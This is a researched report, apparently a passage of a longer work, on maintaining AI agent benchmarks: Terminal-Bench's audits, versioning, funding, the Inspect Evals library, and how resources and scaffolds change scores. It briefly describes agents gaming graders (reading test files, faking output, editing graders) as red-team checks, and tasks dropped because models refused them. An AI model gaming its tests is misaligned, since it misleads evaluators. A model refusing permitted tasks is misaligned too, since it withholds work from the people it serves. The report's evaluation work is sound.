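Some material from 2026 calls Terminal-Bench 3.0 "Frontier-Bench". The team asked for contributions to "Terminal-Bench 3.0" in March, but later described the work in progress as Frontier-Bench, the successor to Terminal-Bench. The community then voted on Discord to rename it Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to Revelo's *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*. Revelo, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, had built its own tasks based on Frontier-Bench and renamed those too, so its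 "Terminal Bench 3.0" results come from a different set of tasks.

As of early December 2026, the current version is 4.1. Snorkel AI announced on 9 November that this version keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 but has graders that are more reliable and harder to trick. It also offers a set of 63 tasks for people without graphics processors.

### The audit behind version 2.1

People and language models reviewed the tasks in version 2.0 before its release, and the team looked for ways to exploit them. Even so, within months the project's issue trackers had more than 50 open reports from users of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues then checked all 89 tasks, as they describe in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). Kelly Buchanan of Stanford also led the 2.1 release, so the auditors could get their repairs into the benchmark. OpenAI could not do the same with Scale's benchmark.

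Three AI agents did most of the searching. The first gathered evidence about each task from its files, past transcripts and users' complaints. The second compared this evidence with a checklist, named any fault and proposed a repair. The third challenged the diagnosis and ran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. None of the agents could change the benchmark, and human maintainers decided which repairs to accept.

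The agents were useful for narrowing the search but not accurate enough to work alone. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex usually gave a task the same diagnosis, though both could still be wrong. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against the repairs that the maintainers eventually made, the workflow had a precision of 57.1% (20 of the 35 tasks it flagged were repaired) and a recall of 71.4% (it flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks). These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its results influenced which tasks the maintainers repaired.

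The 28 repaired tasks include 11 that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had already corrected in its own version of the benchmark. Another five came from other users' reports, and the audit identified 14 more. (These add up to 30 because of overlaps.)

The most common fault, found in 16 tasks, was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests, as in many of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI criticised. In query-optimize, for example, the grader rejected any solution that changed the database file by even one byte, but the instructions didn't include this rule. The Terminal-Bench team's release note from May describes another mismatch in the same task, where the tests required a different SQL dialect from the one specified in the instructions.

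A maintainer can fix a mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests by changing either one. Z.ai rewrote the instructions to spell out what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because more explicit instructions can give away part of the answer. Changing the tests is harder to do well, but it avoids the long, over-specified task descriptions that Snorkel AI criticised in SWE-bench Pro.

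Twelve tasks broke after release because something outside them had changed, such as a software package, a website or an online service. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift. The May release note counts only nine such tasks. Cheaper AI models were poor at recognising drift, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.41, so the auditors rely on rerunning the reference solution, since a failure where it once passed shows that something has changed.

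Finally, eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or computing power. Their contributors had set the limits from their own usage, and sometimes the reference solution barely stayed within them. The team raised the limits to at least one and a half times what the reference solution needed.

Unlike OpenAI, Buchanan and colleagues name every faulty task they found and give the causes, the repairs, and the pass rate before and after. Readers can therefore check whether a repair made a task too easy.

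### Scores rose, but the order barely changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and most scored higher on 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Two of the 14 agents listed there lost up to one percentage point.

Five of the 28 repaired tasks account for about 3.4 of the roughly 4.2 points that the repairs add to the average score on the 89-task benchmark. In one of them, polyglot-c-py, which asks for a single program that works in both C and Python, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the team changed only the tests. The other four rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. In an earlier version of the paper, Buchanan, Linderman and Re also estimated that 28.8% of the tokens agents spent on failed attempts at the 28 tasks in version 2.0 were wasted on work that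 version 2.1 treats as solvable.

Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. The biggest drop, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on overfull-hbox, where a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones. Four other tasks changed only in their reference solution, which agents don't see, so their pass rates should have stayed the same. Three of them still fell by 5 to 7 points, most likely by chance. Small changes on a single task therefore mean very little, even when averaged over many agents.

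To compare the order of the agents on the two versions, Buchanan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places an agent moved. The same order twice gives 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. The result was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, this means the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. None moved more than three.

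Fixing unfair tests can raise scores without changing the rankings much, because an unfair test lowers the score of every agent that could otherwise pass it. But the two weakest agents scored slightly lower on 2.1. They rarely solve hard tasks, and 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard.

Switching from version 2.0 to version 2.1 would not have changed a choice between a strong model and a weak one, but it could have reversed a choice between close competitors. Running in Codex, GPT-5.4 led the older GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points on version 2.0 and trailed it by 1.8 on version 2.1. Opus 4.6 scored higher in Terminus 2, the team's own simple scaffold, than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but lower on version 2.1.

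The gap between two scores can also change a lot while their order stays the same. GPT-5.4 in Codex led Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by 18 points before the repairs and by about 7 afterwards. That change would matter to a company deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price. It would also matter to a regulator whose rule applied to any model scoring above 65%, because Opus 4.6 in Claude Code exceeded that threshold only on version 2.1.

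The correlation of 0.958 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 61 of the 89 tasks are the same in both versions, whereas Hardt's evidence for stable rankings came from entirely new images. Version 3.0 has new tasks, so it allows a comparison closer to Hardt's. Terminal-Bench published scores on both 2.1 and 3.0 for six models. Claude Fable 5 leads on both, but Grok 4.5 drops from second to fourth, and the rank correlation for the six is 0.77. The five models behind Fable 5 were within five points of one another on 2.1, so their order was partly luck. Six models are too few to settle much, but the result supports Hardt's evidence for stable rankings where score differences are large, and gives little reason to trust rankings based on small differences.

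### Which results survive a new version

After the 2.1 repairs, anyone who wanted comparable scores had to rerun agents. In Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, Marten argues that this expense is one reason faulty benchmarks go unfixed. He proposes borrowing semantic versioning from software development, where users can tell from the parts of a version number how much an update will affect them.

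Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers such as 4.0.0. If a change affects what the agent works with, such as the instructions, files, tools or time limit, the first number goes up and agents must attempt the task again. Adding or removing tasks also raises the first number. If only the grader changes, the second number goes up and the team applies the new grader to saved work. If the change shouldn't affect scores, as with a correction to the documentation, the third number goes up and the old results stand. Each task has its own version number, and the benchmark's number follows the biggest change to any task.

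Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and its leaderboard lists 20 agents, each with five trials per task, for a total of 10,000 trials. In the next version, the maintainers rewrite the instructions for 10 tasks and correct the graders of 15 others. The 10 rewritten tasks need 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 new trials. The 15 with new graders need 15 × 20 × 5 = 1,500 regradings, which take some computing time but don't require running the agents again. The other 7,500 results carry over. If all the tasks cost about the same to run, the update costs about a tenth as much as a full rerun.

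Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the grader in separate containers. When the agent finishes, Harbor saves the agent's files and copies them to the grader's container. If the team later corrects the grader, it can regrade the saved files. The separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with its own tests.

Versions before 3.0 did not follow the rule. Of the 28 repairs that Buchanan and colleagues list, 17 changed the instructions, the environment or the resource limits. Under the current system, those changes would have made 2.1 a new major version. Six of the other repairs would have needed only regrading, and five changed only the reference solution.

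The move from 4.0 to 4.1 appears to have been a simple regrade. Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%, a net change of three trials out of 330 (66 tasks with five trials each). Version 4.0 required much more work because it gave every task the same new time limit, so every agent had to attempt every task again. The costs that Snorkel AI lists for 22 entries on the 4.0 leaderboard add up to about $80,000.

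The rule also has weaknesses. Nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, so the model drops out of the comparison as soon as a task it attempted changes. Maintainers must also judge which changes are harmless. For example, the team lets old results stand after it ties a task to one version of an outside software package. That is reasonable if earlier agents used the same version, but some may have used a newer one that behaved differently.

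### Checks on new tasks

In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's senior reviewers, describes several checks that new tasks go through before release. Software first checks the format of the files, and an AI judge assesses the task against 35 criteria, including whether the instructions alone are enough for someone to work out what the tests require.

The reference solution for each Terminal-Bench task has to earn full marks. If it fails, either the task is broken or the task author's solution is wrong. An agent that does nothing has to score zero, because a task it can pass doesn't test any ability. Both checks are easy to run, so the team repeats them whenever anyone changes the task.

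Next, leading agents attempt the task normally, and reviewers read the transcripts. If no agent solves the task, it might be hard or unfair, and the transcripts can show whether the agents lacked some skill or followed the instructions and failed anyway. The reviewers also run an agent told to cheat, for example by reading the test files, faking its output or editing the grader. If it succeeds, the task's author usually has to rewrite the grader.

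These checks are more thorough than those behind SWE-bench, but faulty tasks still get through. As with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, a grader can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones. The cheating agent can expose only the loopholes that today's models can find. Marten expects new agents to keep finding loopholes and valid solutions that nobody anticipated, so he argues for releasing benchmarks early and repairing them as reports come in.

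Bauer retested the finished task set for version 3.0 and found that some of the hardest tasks were impossible as written, though all had passed the earlier checks. Some had instructions that conflicted with the grader, and others had time limits too short for the work that the reference solution assumed. He also ran tasks in parallel and one after another, which exposed failures that a single clean run would miss. The team fixed many of these faults before releasing 3.0, but fixed some only in 4.0.

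### What version 4.0 removed and repaired

Version 4.0 came out about a month after 3.0. The Terminal-Bench team repaired the instructions, environments or graders of 19 tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20) and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two prompted models to refuse, two had solutions available online, and two had unresolved faults or compatibility problems.

The team considers a task too easy, or "saturated", when every size of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Such a task can't distinguish those models from one another, though it can still distinguish them from older or weaker ones. Removing it also changes every model's score.

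Removing tasks from a benchmark can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. An agent that solves 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%. If the maintainers remove two tasks that it always solves, its score falls to 31.9% (23 of 72). If they instead remove two that it always refuses, its score rises to 34.7% (25 of 72). Removing tasks that models refuse makes sense if the aim is to measure skill, but it helps the developers whose models refuse, and buyers whose own work might trigger refusals would want to know about them.

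In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) questions whether benchmarks need harder tasks as often as their makers think. Hu rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of the saturation came from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. On a benchmark of programming contests, the top ten agents tied when scored on whether they beat the median human, although their contest scores differed. Hu also reran part of Terminal-Bench and found that models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests ignored.

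Partial credit would let maintainers keep some tasks, and their record of scores, for longer. It suits tasks with a natural scale, such as making a program run faster. A half-configured web server is harder to grade, because it may be no more useful to its owner than an untouched one. For tasks like that, removing the ones that everybody solves, as the team does, is easier to defend.

### The cost of changing the yardstick

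When version 3.0 was released in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 34.4%. By late November, Snorkel AI listed a best score of 71.2% on version 4.1, for a system called Copilot Fusion. Agents improved a great deal in those four months, but some of the difference comes from changes to the benchmark.

Models that appear on both leaderboards give some idea of how much scores differ between versions. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 34.4% to 37.3%. A near tie became a lead of about seven points for Fable 5 without a new release of either model. Different settings may explain part of this, and so may chance, since the margins of error on 4.0 are nearly four points for both models. Someone who overlooked the version numbers would conclude that Fable 5 had improved by almost a third.

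Keeping a benchmark fixed avoids that mistake but leaves its faults uncorrected. Epoch AI takes its Terminal-Bench data from the 2.0 leaderboard, so its results form one consistent series. But the polyglot task is still nearly impossible to pass in that version, so an agent that does the work correctly can appear to have reached the limit of its ability.

Frequent repairs are worthwhile when a grader is plainly wrong, because comparing this year's agents with last year's is of little use if the test rejects correct answers. The case for removing easy tasks is weaker. Keeping them does less harm, since they compress the differences between models' scores but are still graded correctly. Maintainers could also move them into a separate set and keep publishing scores on it.

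Running the same agents on successive versions would solve much of the remaining problem. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues ran the same 19 agents before and after the repairs, so readers could see how far scores had shifted. A similar comparison for each major version, under identical settings, would let readers relate old results to new ones. Developers would also have to say which version they used. Harbor asks anyone who reports Terminal-Bench 3.0 on a model card to give the exact version number and refer to the matching leaderboard.

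### Who pays, and what they can influence

Maintaining Terminal-Bench requires constant funding, and much of it comes from companies with an interest in the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute gave grants for the leaderboard runs on version 4.0. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sponsored version 3.0, along with the cloud company Modal and several data companies, including Scale AI and Snorkel AI. US government science agencies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others supported the 2.1 audit.

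The team also wants developers to use its benchmark. When Anthropic included Terminal-Bench on the Claude 4 model card in May 2025, the team announced that it was "thrilled". Marten acknowledges that people who build benchmarks want the leading labs to adopt them and so don't like to point out flaws in their own work.

Several things limit what a funder could gain. The companies compete, so a change that plainly favoured one would annoy the rest. Anyone can read the reported faults, the team's decisions about them and the resulting repairs. The team published its definition of saturation, so outsiders can check whether a removed task met it. A trial on the leaderboard gets no credit if the agent found the solution online, whichever company made the model.

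The team has also turned down changes that a developer wanted. Z.ai had adapted its version of the tasks to Claude Code and added a note to five of them telling the agent it could not view images. Version 2.1 left out those adaptations and used Z.ai's fixes for only four of the 11 tasks in which Z.ai had found faults.

Public records help less with choices that have no single right answer, such as which kinds of work to include, which faults to fix first and how much time agents should get. The eight-hour limit in version 4.0 follows a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Gian Segato, who devised the method, ran the calibration for 4.0 and had advised the team on 3.0. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, gained about 11 points each between the two versions. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained only 2.5 and its Sonnet 5 lost about two,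 so the new version did not favour all of the company's models. The limit is also long enough that leading models rarely reach it. Still, it would be better for someone without a model on the leaderboard to repeat the calibration.

Snorkel AI, one of the data companies involved, has a different interest because it supplies datasets to AI developers, including one called Terminal-Bench+. It also contributes tasks to the benchmark, helps review them and funds the project through a grants programme that it expanded to $30 million in October 2026. If developers train on data that closely resembles the benchmark, their scores may rise faster than their agents' general ability. Publishing every repair to the benchmark doesn't address this, because the training data is separate.

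## Inspect Evals: funding and running a shared library of benchmarks

The maintainers of Inspect Evals look after more than 120 benchmarks, most of which other people designed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped found the library in 2024 and funded its upkeep, and public bodies in Britain and the United States use it. In May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting new benchmarks because they could no longer keep so many working in one package.

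### The framework and the library

In May 2024, UK AISI publicly released Inspect, software for building and running tests of AI models. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes three main parts of a test. The dataset holds the tasks, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, with a single prompt or by running an agent with tools. The scorer grades that answer. Inspect also saves a log of each run for researchers to read. Because Inspect is an evaluation harness, the tasks have to come from somewhere else.

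Inspect Evals is a collection of published benchmarks that volunteers and paid engineers have rewritten to run in Inspect. The benchmarks include SWE-bench and Cybench, which consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In November 2024, Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the project was started because organisations had been privately writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. With the library, anyone could run an agent benchmark with a single command.

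Different teams run the Inspect Evals library and the Inspect framework, as Jay Bailey, who led the library's technical work, explained in an online discussion. People often confuse the two projects. UK AISI hired Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI safety programmes, to manage the library from January 2025. AISI now develops the framework with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded.

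Several evaluators have replaced their own software with Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which Apollo dropped its in-house framework, partly to avoid duplicating others' work. According to METR's *Vivaria*, METR is also moving from its own tool to Inspect. UK AISI has helped Apollo, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adopt its tools for isolating the code that agents run. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used Inspect's built-in agent for the agentic benchmarks. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

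Arcadia Impact lists AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as users of the library. CAISI based its version of Cybench on the library's copy. Some evaluators also run the library's benchmarks to check that they have set up a new model properly, or to investigate a surprising result from another test. A fault in the library could therefore affect a government's assessment even if the published report doesn't mention Inspect Evals.

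### Why evaluators want a maintained copy

Researchers usually write a benchmark's code to produce the results in one paper. Evaluators may want to run it on hundreds of machines at once, or use it to test a model before release. Arcadia argues that the original authors have too little incentive to do the checking and engineering these uses require.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia made its copies of benchmarks. Volunteer engineers worked for five weeks in groups of five to ten, each under one project manager. They first wrote a plan for the benchmark's scope, scoring and verification, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. They then wrote the code and tested one another's versions on part of the data. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete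 the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.

Finally, the maintainers ran leading models and checked whether the scores were within 5% of the original results. Larger differences were fairly common, because authors often don't publish settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Cost limited this check. Contributors ran the whole benchmark when they could, but they often used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10% to 20% of the data. Such a sample is usually too small to confirm a match within 5%. If a model solves about half of a benchmark's tasks, its score on a random 100 of them will be off by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time by chance. The check can catch a grader that rejects every answer, but it will probably miss an error that affects one task in 50.

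Running each task several times reduces some of the noise, and Abbas and colleagues use a rule to decide when further repeats are a waste of money:

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here σᵢ² is how much a model's results vary when it repeats task i, E[σᵢ²] is the average of this over all tasks, K is the number of repeats, and Var(x̄) is how much the average result varies from one task to another. The maintainers estimate these quantities by running 100 tasks ten times each. If the average variance within a task is 0.10 and the variance between tasks is 0.15, the left side is 0.10 with one attempt per task, which is too large to ignore. Five attempts reduce it to 0.02 and ten to 0.01, so going from five to ten doubles the number of runs but adds very little precision.

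Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a shared copy can spread its errors to everyone who uses it. If three organisations use the same faulty copy of Cybench, their scores will agree, so the mistake is less likely to be investigated than if each had written its own version and one organisation's scores differed.

### What upkeep costs

In September 2025, Arcadia asked for donations on Manifund, a website for funding individual projects. It had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff working on the library. As the number of users and contributors grew, Arcadia asked AISI to pay for 3.0. AISI's budget was limited, and the contract now had to include 20% value-added tax. The new contract was worth £53,000 for September to November and reduced capacity to 1.2 full-time staff.

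Arcadia expected slower reviews and a backlog of bugs. The maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days, and to follow up on code changes within 24 hours. They calculated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, but they expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal gives no period for these hours. The 68 hours did not allow for growing demand, or for prominent users who sometimes needed help within about a day.

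Arcadia asked for a bridge grant of $50,000. This would raise the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. At that rate, the library would cost £360,000 a year, or about £4,000 for each of the roughly 90 benchmarks it then held.

The money came through Manifund's regrantors, who are given budgets to fund projects of their choice. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, contributed $10,000, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested that the library deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions. Two governments used the library for testing AI, but until a larger funder appeared, it depended partly on grants from a few individuals.

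### The faults that users reported

Arcadia had also asked users what needed fixing, and received detailed answers from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Some benchmarks crashed. Others finished but gave misleading scores, because a tool was badly configured or nobody had noticed an agent exploiting a loophole. Some had faulty tasks, as SWE-bench did. Users didn't trust the copies enough to skip their own checks, so several organisations were again doing the same work separately.

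Some benchmarks also stopped working entirely when a piece of Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0. Other updates can change a benchmark's behavior without producing an error, much like the task drift in Terminal-Bench. A library can also lose its data. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* notes that MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, went offline after a copyright notice from the Art of Problem Solving.

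Users also complained that they had to edit the source code to change a grader, an agent or its environment, which could introduce new faults. Large evaluations were difficult too, since users had to coordinate hundreds of parallel runs and handle the failures themselves.

The appeal also included praise from an AISI researcher, who described the benchmarks as high-quality, and a volunteer, who said reviews usually took less than a day. But Arcadia had requested those statements to support its fundraising, while the complaints came from a general call for feedback. The complaints are therefore better evidence of the library's condition, though Arcadia had some reason to emphasise problems that more money could fix.

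### From library to register

Inspect Evals held more than 120 benchmarks when it stopped accepting code for new ones on 8 May 2026. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* gave the number as more than 200 the following month, but that figure probably counts individual tests, since some benchmarks contain several. Benchmark authors now keep their code in their own repositories and ask Inspect Evals to list it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to two conflicts that became harder to manage as the library grew.

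One trade-off in running Inspect Evals was between stable results and ease of use. Keeping a benchmark's results stable means fixing the exact version of every piece of software it depends on. But users installed the whole library as one package, and a Python installation normally holds only one version of each dependency, so two benchmarks that need different versions of the same tool can't both work in it. The maintainers could have put each benchmark in a separate container, but that would have made the library harder to use and develop.

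Quality also conflicted with open access. Users wanted reliable benchmarks, which required thorough checks. But making every contributor pass those checks discouraged submissions and took a lot of reviewing time. The maintainers did not think this could continue as submissions increased.

They took their solution partly from Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers. Helm's developers once kept its installation packages, called "charts", in a single repository. When that grew too large, charts moved to separate repositories, and users now find them through a website called Artifact Hub. Helm is a good precedent for organising a large collection, but less so for ensuring quality. Users will often notice a broken chart because it fails to install the software, while a broken benchmark can run normally and produce a believable but incorrect score.

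To add a benchmark to the register, an author submits a short file that describes it and points to a fixed version of its code. Users download that version and install it separately, so an update to one benchmark can't break another. This largely resolves the conflict over software versions but adds a few steps for the user. Benchmarks already in the library stay there and work as before. The maintainers chose open access as their approach to quality.

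### Who is responsible for errors

Before the change, contributors worked through the standards in Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*. A maintainer then read the code and added the benchmark only when satisfied that it was correct. Those standards are optional for the register.

Inspect Evals still runs some checks on each submission. Software confirms that the description file is complete, the code is public and the chosen version exists. Anthropic's Claude then reads the code to check whether the tasks are there, the description is accurate and anything looks malicious, such as an attempt to steal passwords. A maintainer can overrule Claude's objections. None of these checks establishes whether the grader accepts correct answers or whether the scores match those in the original paper.

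Anyone who updates a listing vouches for the new version of the benchmark. In practice, the author or whoever submits the update is responsible for its accuracy, while the library's maintainers remain responsible for the older benchmarks whose code they hold.

Pinning a benchmark to one version also preserves that version's mistakes. If an author repairs a grader, people who follow the register's instructions will keep running the faulty one until somebody updates the listing. The displayed results may come from yet another version, although the listing records which one. It is unclear whether authors must also pin the versions of outside files such as datasets. The page explaining the register includes this among four requirements, but the submission guide lists only the other three. If an author doesn't pin these files, the benchmark can change while its code stays the same.

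The register therefore depends on benchmark authors to do work that they had little incentive to do, according to Arcadia's appeal eight months earlier. Staff at AISI and CAISI were already checking benchmarks before using them, but a student or a small company probably can't. On the other hand, the old reviews had let many faults through, and an author usually understands a benchmark better than a volunteer who copies it. The maintainers also plan to show which of their standards each listed benchmark meets, which would be most useful if it covered grading accuracy as well as code quality.

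Some benchmarks are now available for Inspect in more than one version. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests for the framework, lists SWE-bench Verified twice, once from Inspect Evals and once from Inspect Harbor, a separate collection from Meridian Labs. It also lists two copies of SWE-bench Pro, and describes only one as blocking agents' access to the project's history and to GitHub, where they might find the answer. Both copies have 731 tasks, so they appear to predate Scale's repaired version. Anyone reporting a SWE-bench Pro score from Inspect therefore needs to specify which copy they ran.

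### A new custodian and fewer contributors

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains Inspect Evals. It had taken over by 25 September 2026, the release date of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). The release notes give neither a date nor a reason for the handover. Bailey had mentioned a restructure while Arcadia was still in charge. The page explaining the register directs authors to a template that Generality Labs created.

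UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists Generality Labs as the maintainer but doesn't state who pays for the work now. The package still lists AISI as its author, and its code remains in a UK government account on GitHub, so users could easily assume that a government body checks the benchmarks.

Both releases also limit code submissions to contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can describe it and upload logs that show it. This rule is stricter than the earlier one in Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, which still welcomed bug fixes from the community when the maintainers revised it after closing the library to new benchmarks.

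The maintainers have not explained the new rule in either release, but the most likely reason is the time it takes to review other people's code. Arcadia already attributed much of its growing workload to reviews in 2025. Coding agents have since made it much easier to produce a plausible fix, but someone still has to check that it is correct. The contribution guide required people to review and test any code their agents wrote and asked them not to let an AI answer reviewers' comments, probably because the maintainers had already had these problems.

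Logs may also be more useful to the maintainers than an outsider's patch, because they show what the agent did and how the grader scored it. But an outsider who already has a fix now has to wait for someone else to make it. The smaller group seems active, since the package went from version 0.22 to 0.30 in about two months.

### Grants for new benchmarks

Arcadia's $50,000 bridge grant was small compared with the money available for creating benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) announced $3 million for "the research and development of open benchmarks". Successful applicants receive money, expert help producing data, or engineering support. Hugging Face, Harbor and other partners contribute advice and credits for their platforms.

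The February announcement calls for benchmarks with more realistic environments, longer tasks and more complicated outputs. It doesn't mention repairing old tasks, updating software or answering bug reports. Elsewhere on the page, Snorkel AI says the programme funds "benchmarks and infrastructure", so it could support some upkeep, but its stated purpose is to produce new tests.

The library's own funding was similarly split. AISI paid for development and maintenance, while the charitable funder Open Philanthropy funded the volunteer groups that added benchmarks. Each new benchmark needed upkeep, so Open Philanthropy's grants also increased the maintenance that AISI had to pay for.

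Funders sometimes pay for maintenance, as they have for Terminal-Bench. But AI developers use Terminal-Bench scores to promote their models, so they benefit directly from its accuracy and reputation. A library of other people's benchmarks attracts less attention, even when governments depend on it.

Grant-makers could include several years of upkeep in the budget for a new benchmark. At Arcadia's average of about £4,000 a year, five years would add about £20,000. Agent benchmarks would probably cost more, because the average includes many simple question-and-answer tests that have no containers to maintain.

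## How hardware, time limits and scaffolds change the scores

Hardware, time limits and scaffolds can each change an agent's score by more than the gap between neighbouring entries on a leaderboard. Chance can also change a score by several points.

### What extra memory buys

When Anthropic set up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a cloud service that runs containers across many machines, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

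The cause was how each system enforced its limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a container and the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a container that briefly needed a little more memory was shut down. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed the figure for a while.

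In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no cap. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, and container errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell to 2.1%, but the pass rate changed by less than two points, which could be chance. Most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the pass rate rose by almost four more points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, about two points of that gain must have come from trials that had previously failed without crashing. Agents were now solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

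The task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of Python data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python. Which approach scores better depends on the memory limit. Both are reasonable to test, but readers can't tell from the score alone which one the benchmark favored.

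Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use, but narrow enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met that standard, but this figure won't suit every benchmark. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and when Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual amount on 227 of them, scores rose by only 1.54 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern in several Claude models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

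It also reports, without measurements, that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day. Models probably respond more slowly when many people are using them, and slower responses use up more of the agent's time limit.

### Time limits and the 30-point gap between scaffolds

Time limits can matter much more than memory, and scaffolds can also change scores substantially. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both Codex and Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's simple scaffold. Their revised paper reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 about 20 points lower.

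They then let the agents work for up to 32 times the standard limit. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Codex had mostly been faster, and Terminus 2 could complete nearly as many tasks given enough time. Speed matters to a programmer waiting for a repair, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous task at all. That person would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the original scores.

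More than half of the failed trials on version 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although the models differed too. The grader still checks whatever a timed-out agent leaves behind, and 11.8% of those trials pass. Even at the longest time limit, small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B still failed many tasks. These figures exclude trials that ended in infrastructure faults, such as a crashed container or an interruption at the model's provider. These faults ended about 27% of the trials Buchanan and colleagues had collected.

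A task's environment can also suit one scaffold better than another. Claude Code crashed in some Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers because they lacked procps, a small package of system tools. Z.ai reported that repairing the environments for Claude Code, before correcting any instructions, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Why other studies find smaller scaffold effects

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks sampled from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark of the same kind from Alibaba. Each model ran in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between any two scaffolds. The largest gap was between MiniMax's 46% in OpenCode and 38% in Goose. A separate breakdown in the paper lists 22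 and 17 solved tasks for these runs, or 44% and 34%, so the 8-point figure is approximate.

The results differ partly because the teams compared different things. Vats and Golev gave their three scaffolds almost the same prompts and a 15-minute limit, which removed some of the usual differences between scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues compared a company's own product with a generic scaffold, and their 30-point figure is the worst case among the models they tried.

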